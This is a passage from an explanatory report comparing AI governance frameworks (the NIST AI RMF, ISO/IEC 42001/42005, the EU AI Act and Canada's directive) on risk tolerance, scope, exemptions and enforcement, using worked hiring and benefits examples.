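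The OECD's work could have more effect if governments used it when they buy AI. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments count a meaningful Hiroshima report in a supplier's favour. A public hospital could go further and ask bidders to match each safeguard in their report to a risk in the hospital's use of the tool. It could then write those safeguards into the contract, which a court can enforce.

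## How does NIST's AI Risk Management Framework work?

The NIST framework has far more practical detail than the OECD's principles, but like them it has no pass mark. Congress called for it in a 2020 law, and NIST published it in January 2023 after three public workshops and two drafts. NIST is a measurement and standards agency with no power to regulate AI, so the framework is voluntary, although some state laws have given companies credit for following it.

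### Risk and trustworthiness

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. It has no formula for combining the two. A common choice is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability × magnitude

Suppose a CV-sorting tool has one fault that is certain to reject 5 good candidates a year and another that has a 1% chance of rejecting 500. The expected harm is the same (0.01 × 500 = 5), but an employer might worry more about the second fault, since 500 wrongful rejections could include almost everyone from one town or one ethnic group. Under the framework, the employer decides how to rank the two faults.

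NIST also names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The questions in the table apply them to the CV-sorting tool.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Question about the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does its intended job consistently | Do high-ranked candidates turn out to be good at the work? |
| Safe | It doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment | Could it put an unqualified person in a dangerous job? |
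| Secure and resilient | It resists attacks and recovers from unexpected events | Can applicants raise their rank with hidden text? |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs | Do applicants know that software ranks them? |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what an output means | Can a recruiter find out why someone ranked low? |
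| Privacy-enhanced | It protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over their data | Does it infer illness from gaps in a CV? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation deals with harmful bias and discrimination | Does it wrongly reject more women than men? |

The EU's seven requirements list human oversight and environmental impact separately, whereas the NIST framework covers them among the tasks it sets for organisations.

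Validity is the foundation of trustworthiness, because a hiring tool that can't recognise a good candidate isn't trustworthy however well it protects privacy. According to NIST, trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", so excellent security can't make up for unfairness. In Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, a low score in one area can offset a high one in another.

The characteristics can also conflict. When data are sparse, for example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which may affect fairness. NIST accepts that analysis can reveal such a trade-off without showing how to resolve it, and asks organisations to make that choice openly and justify it.

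### The four functions

The practical part of the framework has four functions:

1. Govern: set up the policies, responsibilities and culture for managing risk.
2. Map: work out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
3. Measure: test the system and track the risks.
4. Manage: decide what to do about the risks, then carry on monitoring.

The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of which describe a result the organisation should achieve. Govern applies to the whole organisation. Under it, senior executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (Govern 2.3), and the organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems (Govern 1.6). The other three functions mostly apply to one system at a time.

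Users can choose which subcategories to apply. Once they have set up the basics of Govern, they can carry out the functions in any order, though NIST expects most to start with Map. An online playbook suggests actions for each subcategory, and NIST tells organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" of these as they find relevant. As with HUDERIA, an outsider can therefore learn little from a company's claim to follow the framework.

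### One hazard, from Map to Manage

The following example uses invented figures. A supermarket chain wants to buy the CV-sorting tool, and its personnel director worries that the tool makes more mistakes about women than about men.

The chain starts by documenting the tool's purpose, the people it could affect and the laws that apply (Map 1.1). NIST's *Map*, a chapter of the playbook, suggests examining how changing the model's objective would alter which candidates get an interview. The chain must also consider whether it needs AI for this task at all.

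The chain then sets its risk tolerance (Map 1.5). The playbook advises organisations to look first for limits in existing regulations and professional guidelines. If there are none, they should define a reasonable tolerance themselves, including a maximum above which they won't use the system. The chain decides to compare the shares of qualified men and women whom the tool wrongly rejects, and to accept a gap of at most 5 percentage points.

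The chain estimates the likelihood and magnitude of the harm (Map 5.1) by working out what that limit means for applicants. About 2,000 qualified women apply each year, so each percentage point of the gap means 20 more are wrongly rejected, and a gap of 5 points would mean 100 a year.

The chain then chooses how to measure the tool's risks, starting with the most serious, and records any it can't measure (Measure 1.1). To test for bias (Measure 2.11), it runs the tool on 1,000 past applications from people whom experienced recruiters have judged qualified, half of them men and half women.

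| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Wrongly rejected | 50 | 80 |
| Error rate | 10% | 16% |

The 6-point gap can sound large or small depending on how the chain reports it. The tool's error rate is 60% higher for women than for men, but a qualified woman's chance of getting through is 93% of a qualified man's (84% divided by 90%). The framework doesn't prescribe either measure. The law offered little guidance when NIST published the framework, because US regulators and courts had no uniform way to measure unlawful bias, as NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains.

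NIST also wants organisations to report how uncertain their measurements are. For samples of this size, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500 + 0.16 × 0.84 / 500) ≈ 0.042

or about 4.2 points. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points, so the tool may be comfortably within the chain's limit or far outside it. The framework has no rule for that situation. A cautious chain would test more applications before deciding. It should also involve people who didn't build the tool, either independent assessors or experts from elsewhere in the organisation (Measure 1.3).

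The chain now has to decide whether to go ahead (Manage 1.1). The measured gap is above the chain's own limit, so it shouldn't use the tool as it stands. The framework lists four possible responses to a serious risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it (Manage 1.3). The chain could mitigate the risk by asking the vendor to retrain the model, or avoid it by not buying the tool. It could also transfer the risk through a contract that makes the vendor pay for any lawsuits, but this would protect only the chain, not the women the tool rejects.

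Suppose the vendor retrains the model and a larger test shows a gap of 3 points, with the whole margin of error below 5. The chain buys the tool and documents the remaining risk (Manage 1.4). It also needs a plan for monitoring the tool in use, including how people can appeal and how staff can override it (Manage 4.1).

Monitoring this hazard is harder than testing for it, because the chain never finds out how good the rejected applicants were. Recruiters would have to read a random sample of rejected CVs every month without seeing the tool's scores. In the playbook, NIST also suggests analysing the number and type of appeals, and how often staff override the system. Few appeals would be weak evidence that the tool is fair, since applicants who receive a standard rejection letter may not know that software was involved.

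Someone must have the responsibility and the means to switch the tool off if the gap rises above 5 points again (Manage 2.4). The chain should also tell the people affected about errors (Manage 4.3), here by writing to applicants it wrongly turned down.

### Who decides how much risk is too much?

An insurer tests the original version of the same tool and also finds a gap of 6 points. It had set its limit at 8 points, so it buys the tool, documents the risk and starts monitoring. The supermarket chain refused that version, but both companies followed the framework because each set a tolerance, ran a sound test and acted on the result.

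NIST allows this deliberately. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear a risk to achieve its objectives. Organisations should still obey the law, and NIST says they should stop developing or using a system if, for example, it is causing severe harm or poses catastrophic risks. But companies may disagree about whether 120 additional wrongful rejections a year amount to severe harm. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* highlights the advice to stop using a system that exceeds the organisation's maximum tolerance. That advice restrains the insurer only if the insurer chose a strict maximum.

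There is a good case for this flexibility, because the same gap can matter more in one company than in another. A woman who is ranked low at the chain loses the job, but at the insurer she may only wait a few extra days if recruiters read every application and use the tool only to decide which to read first.

A fixed limit could also make things worse if it ignored what the tool would replace. Suppose the insurer's recruiters, working without the tool, wrongly reject 12% of qualified men and 21% of qualified women. The tool would reduce both error rates and narrow the gap from 9 points to 6, but a national limit of 5 points would rule it out and leave the insurer with its more biased recruiters. NIST recognises that organisations need a human baseline for comparisons like this one, though it warns that people and AI systems perform tasks differently.

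NIST would also have struggled to justify a numerical limit. It found no consensus on reliable ways to measure AI risks across different uses, and organisations can game a crude measure. For example, an organisation could meet a limit on the gap in error rates between men and women by rejecting a larger number of qualified men.

The main argument against flexibility is that the company choosing the limit may not bear the risk. The definition of tolerance makes sense for a company deciding how much of its own money to put into a new product. In hiring, most of the harm falls on applicants, who have no say in the insurer's limit. The insurer saves on recruiters' time, so it has a reason to choose a high limit. NIST says in the playbook that decisions about whether to proceed should be independent of stakeholders' financial and reputational interests, but it is hard to see how a company could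 achieve that when its own managers make the decision.

A company could also choose its limit after seeing the test results. Map normally comes before Measure, but the order is optional, and nobody outside the company checks the dates.

Flexibility is a convincing reason to let each company choose its own limit, but a much weaker reason to let it keep that limit secret, because a company can adapt its limit to its circumstances and still publish it. Applicants, journalists and regulators could ask the insurer to explain its limit if it had to announce before testing that it would accept 160 additional wrongful rejections for every 2,000 qualified women. Many companies would probably choose a lower limit as a result. NIST could recommend that companies publish their limits before testing without deciding what those limits should be.

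### Profiles

An organisation or industry can write a profile to adapt the framework to a particular setting, and NIST gives hiring as an example. A company can also compare its current profile with its target profile to work out what it needs to change. For example, if it tests a hiring tool for bias only before buying it but wants to test every month, it can work out what staff and data the extra tests require. NIST doesn't provide a template for profiles, so two companies' profiles may be hard to compare.

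Some profiles apply across industries. The best known covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. NIST released it on 26 July 2024, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. President Biden had called for it in an executive order, according to the introduction reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but NIST still offers the profile.

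The online summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists the 12 risks the profile covers, including harmful bias, breaches of data privacy, help with making chemical or biological weapons, and "confabulation", in which a model presents false information as fact. Confabulation would matter if the CV-sorting tool used a language model to summarise applications, because the model might leave out a nursing qualification or invent a criminal record. A bias test of only the final ranking could miss the cause.

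For each risk, the profile suggests actions under the framework's existing subcategories. One action under Manage 2.2, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Manage 2*, is to compare the system's outputs with the organisation's predefined risk tolerance. The profile therefore adds risks for the insurer to check, but the insurer still sets its own tolerance.

The next profile is for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, and is at a much earlier stage. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out NIST's plans for it in about two pages on 7 April 2026. The profile is meant to help operators choose risk-management practices and explain their requirements for AI systems to suppliers. The note emphasises predictable behaviour, resistance to attack and systems that fail safely. One of its examples is a robot or vehicle with redundant safety systems and a fail-safe controller.

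The note contains no requirements or thresholds yet, and asks operators and others to contribute use cases and identify gaps in existing guidance. Limits may be easier to agree on here than in hiring, because engineers already have standards for how often a safety system may fail, and an operator whose plant breaks down bears much of the cost itself.

### The revision

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change. A notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the web version of the framework's introduction, says that a revised version is in progress. NIST plans to update the playbook afterwards. On 30 September 2026, NIST updated its programme page to call AI "super intelligence", as a new executive order requires, but the page doesn't mention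 a new version of the framework. Version 1.0 therefore appears to be current still.

Two of the three topics, misinformation and climate change, hardly appear in the 2023 framework. Its two main parts never use either term, although Measure 2.12 covers a system's environmental impact. Removing these topics would change the generative AI profile more, because its 12 risks include environmental impact and "information integrity".

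Govern 3 calls for organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks, and Map 1.2 calls for demographic diversity in the teams that study a system's context. The reason is partly practical, since a varied team may notice hazards that a uniform one would miss. Both provisions are likely to change.

The instruction doesn't mention bias or discrimination, so the bias test in Measure 2.11 could stay. But the framework explains fairness in terms of "equality and equity", and NIST will have to decide whether that wording counts as a reference to DEI. Every subcategory is already optional, so removing the test would matter less to a company that never wanted to run it than to a personnel director who uses the framework to persuade colleagues to pay for a bias test.

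### ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005

Nobody issues an official certificate for following the NIST framework. Companies that want a certificate often turn to ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. This management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its work on AI. The organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, assess the effects of its systems on people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

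An outside certification body examines the organisation's documents, interviews staff and checks whether they follow their own procedures. If they do, it issues a certificate for a stated scope, which may be the whole company or a single department. It then returns for regular checks.

If the vendor of the CV-sorting tool has such a certificate, the supermarket chain can reasonably conclude that the vendor has a process for finding and dealing with risks, and that somebody independent has looked at it. The chain would learn less from the vendor's own statement that it follows the NIST framework.

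The chain can't tell from the certificate whether the tool is fair. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum for the gap in error rates, and the auditor doesn't have to run the tool on any CVs. The vendor could know about the 6-point gap, judge it acceptable under its own criteria, record the decision properly and pass the audit. The certificate's scope might not include the CV-sorting tool, so a buyer should check the scope and ask for the test results for the version it is buying. The certificate also doesn't replace a conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act.

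ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is closer to the impact assessments described earlier. It explains how to assess the ways a particular AI system could affect individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse, and how to document the findings. It is guidance, so organisations can't be certified against it, but it can help them carry out the impact assessments that ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

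| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | The organisation and each of its systems | The organisation's management of AI | The effects of a particular system |
| Form | Voluntary outcomes to choose from | Requirements for those who adopt it | Guidance |
| Certificate | No | Yes, for a stated scope | No |
| Who sets the acceptable gap in error rates? | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation |

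The most useful document for a buyer is probably the assessment of the tool itself, if it includes the test results. A certificate makes it more likely that such an assessment exists, but the buyer still has to ask for it.

### Adoption and effect

NIST collects examples of organisations that use its framework, but because organisations choose whether to share them, the examples are a poor guide to how many others use it or how thoroughly. A survey asking whether firms use the framework wouldn't show how thoroughly they use it either, since a firm that has written a two-page policy and a firm that tests every system monthly could both truthfully answer "yes".

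Showing that the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy would require measuring the systems themselves. When NIST published the framework, it left the question of how to measure such improvements to future work and encouraged organisations to evaluate for themselves whether the framework had helped. A useful study would measure, for example, the gap in error rates between groups before and after companies adopted the framework, and compare the change with that at similar companies that hadn't adopted it. Without that comparison, a smaller gap might be due to better models, a lawsuit or a new law.

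## Which systems and organisations does each framework cover?

Any organisation can apply the NIST framework to any AI system. The two binding frameworks, the EU's AI Act and Canada's directive, cover much less. Whether they apply depends on how the software works, what people use it for and which organisation uses it. Even when a framework covers a system, it may leave out some of the harm the system causes.

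### What counts as AI

The AI Act covers software only if it "infers" from its input how to produce an output. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, explain which software passes that test. Machine learning does. So do expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists have written down as rules, such as early programs for medical diagnosis. Four kinds of software are outside the definition:

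1. Tools that speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods, such as a model that helps a satellite operator allocate bandwidth.
2. Basic data processing, in which software follows fixed instructions that people wrote, such as a database filter or an ordinary spreadsheet.
3. Classical heuristics, such as a chess program that judges positions by rules of thumb and has learned nothing from data.
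4. Simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's.

These boundaries are hard to apply. The guidelines count search methods as an AI technique but exclude the chess program, which works by searching through possible moves. They include expert systems but exclude basic data processing, although both consist of rules that people wrote. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), a response by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, also argues that the guidelines are unclear.

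The most important doubt is whether the Act covers logistic regression, a long-established statistical method that combines several facts about a person into a probability, for example that a benefit claim is fraudulent. The guidelines list it among the established methods in the optimisation exclusion and treat long use of a method as a sign that it is only basic data processing, but it is unclear whether that puts a fraud score outside the Act. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that simpler systems can perform as well as complex ones and can also discriminate, as the agency's earlier research on bias showed. It also reports a concern that developers will relabel their AI as traditional software. FRA wants authorities to interpret the definition broadly.

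FRA has the better argument. A claimant whom the software wrongly flags faces the same investigation whether the method dates from the 1950s or last year. Even under a broad definition, most office spreadsheets would escape the Act's main duties, because those duties apply only to listed uses. This weakens the usual defence of a narrow definition, which is that a broad one would bring every office spreadsheet under product law.

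Canada's directive avoids most of this problem because it isn't limited to AI. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision and replaces or assists human judgement. An administrative decision is one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The technique can be anything from hand-written rules to generative AI, so a fraud score based on logistic regression is covered. Systems that only perform plain calculations or apply clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18, are not covered.

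The definitions matter less for the OECD principles and the NIST framework because both are voluntary. An organisation can apply either to a spreadsheet, or choose not to use it even for a system that meets the definition.

### The AI Act's list of uses

Apart from AI in regulated products, a system is high-risk only if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas.

| Area | Example of a listed use |
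|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognising people's emotions from their faces |
| Critical infrastructure | Keeping a water or electricity supply safe |
| Education and training | Deciding who gets a university place |
| Employment | Ranking job applicants |
| Essential services and benefits | Scoring a person's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials to examine visa applications |
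| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting a judge |

Only the uses that Annex III names within each area are high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give many examples. A tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter is high-risk, but one that ranks vacancies for an applicant is not. A tool that decides who gets unemployment benefit is high-risk, but one that decides who gets tax relief falls outside the benefits category, even though the relief may be worth as much to a family. The Commission published the draft, which is not binding, for comment on 19 May 2026. The final version won't be binding either, and Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that it is due by the end of the year.

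### The exemption that providers give themselves

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system with a listed use if the system meets any one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate documents.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a draft.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. An example is a check on whether a teacher's marking has become inconsistent.
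4. It does a preparatory task, such as indexing files.

The idea is that such systems don't materially influence the decision. The provider judges whether a condition applies, but doesn't have to assess separately how much harm the system could do. FRA gives the example of software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help establish their country of origin. It might pass as preparatory, but if it is biased and nobody corrects the bias, the applicant could lose the right to asylum.

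The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so such a system is always high-risk if it has a listed use. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses software to look for inconsistencies in its hiring decisions. The software could otherwise be exempt, but it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which counts as profiling.

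A provider that uses the exemption must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing this registration, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, kept it and shortened the entry. According to EDRi, the provider no longer has to give its reasons for the exemption or list the member states where it sells the system. A journalist could therefore learn from the entry that a vendor had exempted its hiring tool, but not why, or whether it was sold in her country. An authority can still demand the full reasoning. The change saves providers very little work, because they must still write down their reasoning. Entries on policing, migration and border systems were already less open to the public.

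### Canada's decisions

Canada's directive applies to systems that contribute to an administrative decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final decision. It has no list of sensitive areas and no equivalent of the preparatory exemption. It covers decisions about individuals, businesses and the government's own staff.

The difference is clearest with summaries. The Commission's draft exempts software that summarises medical reports for a benefits caseworker, provided that the caseworker reviews the relevant information before deciding. Canada's framework covers a system that summarises a client's information for an officer deciding eligibility. The Canadian rule is safer, because a busy caseworker may have no reason to look for a diagnosis that the summary leaves out.

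The directive still has large gaps:

- Systems that a department developed or bought before April 2020 are outside it unless the department has significantly modified them.
- Research is outside it, although a pilot counts as soon as its results help to decide real cases.
- National security systems are outside it, but the government encourages departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can.
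- Decisions that don't directly affect a particular client's rights or interests are outside it. If software helps a department to choose which local offices to close, thousands of people may have to travel further, but this is probably a policy decision and not an administrative one.

The OECD principles, the NIST framework and ALTAI do not list the uses they cover, so they can apply to film recommendations as easily as to visa decisions.

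### Which organisations

The AI Act covers providers and deployers in both the public and private sectors, though only some deployers must carry out a FRIA. Whether some uses are listed depends on who is acting. Software that assesses eligibility for essential benefits is listed only if a public authority, or someone acting on its behalf, uses it. A company that processes housing benefit for a city is therefore covered, while a charity that uses the same software to distribute its own emergency grants is probably not. Similarly, the Commission says that an accounting firm that looks for money laundering because the law requires it to is acting for itself, so its software doesn't count as a law enforcement system.

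Coverage also depends on the date of sale. Under the amended Act, if a provider has lawfully sold even one copy of an Annex III system before the rules start to apply in December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A supermarket chain could buy a CV-sorting tool in 2029 that has never had to comply. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. EDRi warns that the exemption encourages providers to sell early. It also gives them a reason not to redesign a flawed model, since a significant change would make the rules apply.

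Canada's directive binds about 97 federal institutions. It doesn't bind provinces, cities or private companies, and a vendor has duties only if a department writes them into the contract. The Canada Revenue Agency's founding law puts it outside the directive. This is a serious omission because the agency pays child benefits as well as collecting taxes. The directive covers the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces.

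The OECD principles and the NIST framework exclude no organisation.

### Which harms

All four frameworks cover harm to individuals and discrimination against groups, at least in general terms. They differ more on safety, the environment and harms that no single system causes.

The AI Act covers safety in the most detail, but the 2026 amendments narrowed that coverage. AI in a regulated product can be high-risk if it is a safety component. Software that only improves convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Machinery has moved out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028. EDRi objects that machinery law was designed to stop machines injuring people, and may not deal with a robot that also monitors workers or sets their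 pace. Canada's directive covers physical safety only when an administrative decision is involved, such as approving a medicine, so it would not cover a fault in a government department's delivery robot.

The OECD and NIST frameworks address environmental harm, whereas the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems leave electricity use out of their risk assessments. The impact levels in Canada's directive account for a decision's effects on ecosystems, but not the energy the software consumes.

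None of the frameworks deals well with effects that build up across many systems. Suppose five employers in a town each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If they use different methods and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. If all five buy the same tool and it makes the same mistake about the same CV each time, the chance is one in ten. Those applicants can't find work anywhere in the town. Yet each employer's assessment would show an error rate of 10% in both situations, because each looks at one employer's use of one system.

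The Commission's draft treats several linked AI components as a single system, which stops a provider from splitting a risky product into harmless-looking parts. This doesn't help when the parts belong to different employers. NIST's framework comes closest to addressing that problem, since its examples of harm include damage to supply chains and the global financial system, but a company can't tell how many competitors use the same tool. A regulator could find out by asking the vendor for a list of customers.

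### A rule-based benefits calculator

People can claim a hypothetical benefit for any fortnight in which they earn less than €400. A seasonal worker earns €1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, so she is entitled to 13 payments. The benefits office checks her claims with a program that divides her annual income by 26. The result, €500 a fortnight, is above the limit, so the office demands all 13 payments back.

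The program contains only arithmetic, so it is almost certainly outside the AI Act, even though reclaiming benefits is a use listed in Annex III. If the office replaced it with a machine-learning model that estimated the claimant's fortnightly earnings more accurately, the Act would apply, and she would have more legal protection even though the program was more accurate. With the arithmetic program, she could still rely on data protection law and the courts, but the office would have had no duty under the Act to look for the error beforehand.

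Whether Canada's directive covers the program depends on where the formula came from. If the regulations prescribe averaging, the program only carries out a legal rule and is outside the directive. If officials chose averaging as a shortcut, the program relies on their judgement and is probably covered. This distinction is sensible because an assessment might catch such a shortcut, but it doesn't help when the regulation itself is badly written.

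NIST's definition of AI doesn't mention inference, so the office could apply the framework as written. A test on seasonal workers would quickly have revealed the mistake, but only if the office had thought to run one.

### A CV-ranking tool described as preparatory

The vendor of a CV-sorting tool claims that the tool only prepares CVs for recruiters, who choose which ones to read and make every decision. The vendor therefore treats the tool as exempt under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act.

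On the Commission's reading, the vendor's claim to an exemption fails. Having a human make the final decision doesn't change the tool's purpose, and a system that scores or ranks applicants is evaluating them, not just preparing an evaluation. The tool also predicts how well each person would do the job, which is profiling, and that alone rules out the exemption. But the vendor can sell the tool without anyone approving that claim, so until an authority looks into it, employers may be using a tool that was wrongly treated as exempt.

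Other cases are harder to tell apart. The draft guidelines exempt software that organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search. They treat a tool as high-risk if it takes a recruiter's criteria, searches for matching candidates and produces a shortlist. A recruiter who types "nurse, ten years' experience" into either might get much the same names. The final guidelines would be clearer if they said whether a database loses its exemption once it sorts results by relevance.

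The directive would apply to a CV-screening tool in a Canadian federal department even if the tool's task were only preparatory, because it covers CV screening by name and applies at every stage of a decision. A Canadian supermarket using the same tool would have no duties under the directive. The OECD principles and the NIST framework recommend that both employers consider the tool's effects on applicants, but don't require it.

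### A chatbot that nobody assessed

Caseworkers at a city's benefits office start pasting applications into a general-purpose chatbot and asking whether the applicant qualifies. This saves them an hour a day. No manager has approved it, and the city has never considered itself to be using AI to decide on benefits.

Under the AI Act, whether the chatbot is high-risk depends largely on how its provider describes it. The European Commission says that if the provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses are part of its purpose and the system is high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. If the provider clearly excludes such uses, the chatbot is not high-risk when it goes on sale.

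If the city changes the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one, it takes on the provider's duties. It is unclear whether a few caseworkers' habits count as a change of purpose by the city. If they do, the city needs technical documentation for a model it didn't build. The original provider would normally have to help, but it is excused if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

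The exemption is no easier to apply. In the Commission's examples, a chatbot that tells a caseworker an applicant's age is exempt, while one that answers legal questions about that applicant's case is high-risk. The caseworkers will probably ask both kinds of question in the same conversation. If they use an AI agent that collects the documents, summarises them and drafts the refusal, the city can't exempt each step separately, because the Commission would assess the steps together.

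Canada's guide is much clearer, since it covers a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action. But a department is supposed to begin its assessment at the design phase, and this use of a chatbot never had one. NIST's advice to keep an inventory of AI systems has the same weakness if the inventory is based on purchases. The office would do better to list its decisions and ask the staff who make them what software they use. It would then find the chatbot and probably the faulty calculator.

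### What each framework would miss

The table lists what falls outside each framework's terms, or what an organisation could leave out while still following it. In practice, informal chatbot use could escape all four.

| Framework | Systems and uses | Organisations | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk rules) | Fixed calculations; uses that aren't listed; systems that providers wrongly exempt; unchanged models first sold before the rules apply, unless they are for public authorities | Charities and companies that distribute help on their own behalf, under the benefits category | Electricity use; rejection by many employers with the same tool |
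| Canada's directive | Calculations set by law; policy decisions; research; unmodified systems from before April 2020; national security systems | Provinces, cities, private companies and the federal tax agency | Harm that doesn't come from an administrative decision; effects that build up across departments |
| OECD AI Principles | Software that doesn't infer | None in principle, but no company has to follow them | None by subject, but there is no test for finding any of them |
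| NIST framework | Anything missing from the organisation's own inventory | Any organisation that doesn't adopt it | Harms that the organisation doesn't look for or decides to tolerate |

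## Who can enforce each framework, and what happens if it is ignored?

An organisation may ignore even a framework that clearly covers its system. The table compares the duty, supervisor, sanction, public record and remedy under the four families and under two American laws on automated decisions.

| Framework | Duty | Supervisor | Sanction | Public record | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk rules, from December 2027) | Legal duties on providers and deployers | National authorities; the EU's AI Office for some systems | Fines and orders to comply | EU database, partly closed to the public | Complaint to an authority; explanation of some decisions |
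| Canada's directive | Binding on federal departments | The Treasury Board, inside the government | Internal measures against departments or officials | Published assessments | The usual ways to challenge a decision |
| OECD AI Principles | None in law | None over companies | None | Policy database and voluntary reports | None under the principles themselves |
| NIST framework and ALTAI | None | None | None | None | None |
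| New York City's hiring law | Yearly independent bias audit, and notice to applicants | A city agency | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day | Summary on the employer's website | Complaint to the agency; no right to sue under this law |
| Colorado's 2026 act (from January 2027) | Notice, and disclosure after a bad outcome | State attorney general | Up to $20,000 per violation | No public assessment | Correction of data; human review where commercially reasonable |

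Ignoring ALTAI, the OECD principles or the NIST framework breaks no law. Any force they have comes from elsewhere, such as a contract or a state law that mentions them.

### Fines under the AI Act

Article 99 of the AI Act, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces as amended, sets three maximum fines.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling AI for a banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
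| Breaking most duties of providers and deployers, or the transparency rules | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving an authority false, incomplete or misleading information when it asks | €7.5 million or 1% |

For a large company, the higher of the two amounts applies. A vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million for selling a high-risk hiring tool that breaks the rules. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower amount applies, so a vendor with a turnover of €8 million could pay at most €240,000 for the same breach. The 2026 amendments extended the lower-amount rule to somewhat larger companies, except for banned practices.

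An authority setting a fine must consider, among other things, how many people the breach affected, whether it was intentional and whether the company reported it, so companies have some reason to report their own breaches.

The supervisor is usually a national market surveillance authority. The amendments instead put the Commission's AI Office in charge of systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and of systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office can inspect a company's premises, order access to its systems and charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to comply. The AI Office must publish its decisions, with the names of the parties and any penalties, whereas Article 99 requires member states only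 to report their fines to the Commission once a year.

People affected by an AI system have limited power to enforce the EU AI Act themselves. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account but doesn't have to give the person a remedy. Under Article 86, someone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected applicant could use the explanation as evidence, but she would have to seek compensation under discrimination law.

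Under the amendments, equality bodies and similar authorities now ask the market surveillance authority for a company's documents, and that authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. These bodies can still ask companies directly where other laws allow it. The change could help an equality body that suspects a hiring tool of bias but has no technical staff, provided that the two authorities work together quickly.

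### The penalty for skipping a FRIA

The €15 million maximum fine applies to breaches of Article 26, on how deployers must use high-risk systems, but not to breaches of Article 27, which requires the fundamental rights impact assessment. This is consistent with the Act's recital on penalties, which refers to EU limits for "certain specific infringements" (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*).

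Skipping a FRIA is still a breach. Article 99 requires member states to have effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement of the Act. Where the EU hasn't set a penalty, they can choose fines, warnings or other non-monetary measures. A bank that never assessed its credit-scoring system could therefore face a heavy fine in one country and a warning in another.

Public bodies may face even lower penalties, because each member state decides how far to fine its own authorities. This matters especially for FRIAs, since public bodies are the main group that has to do them. A city that automates its housing benefit decisions, for example, might break Article 27 without being fined.

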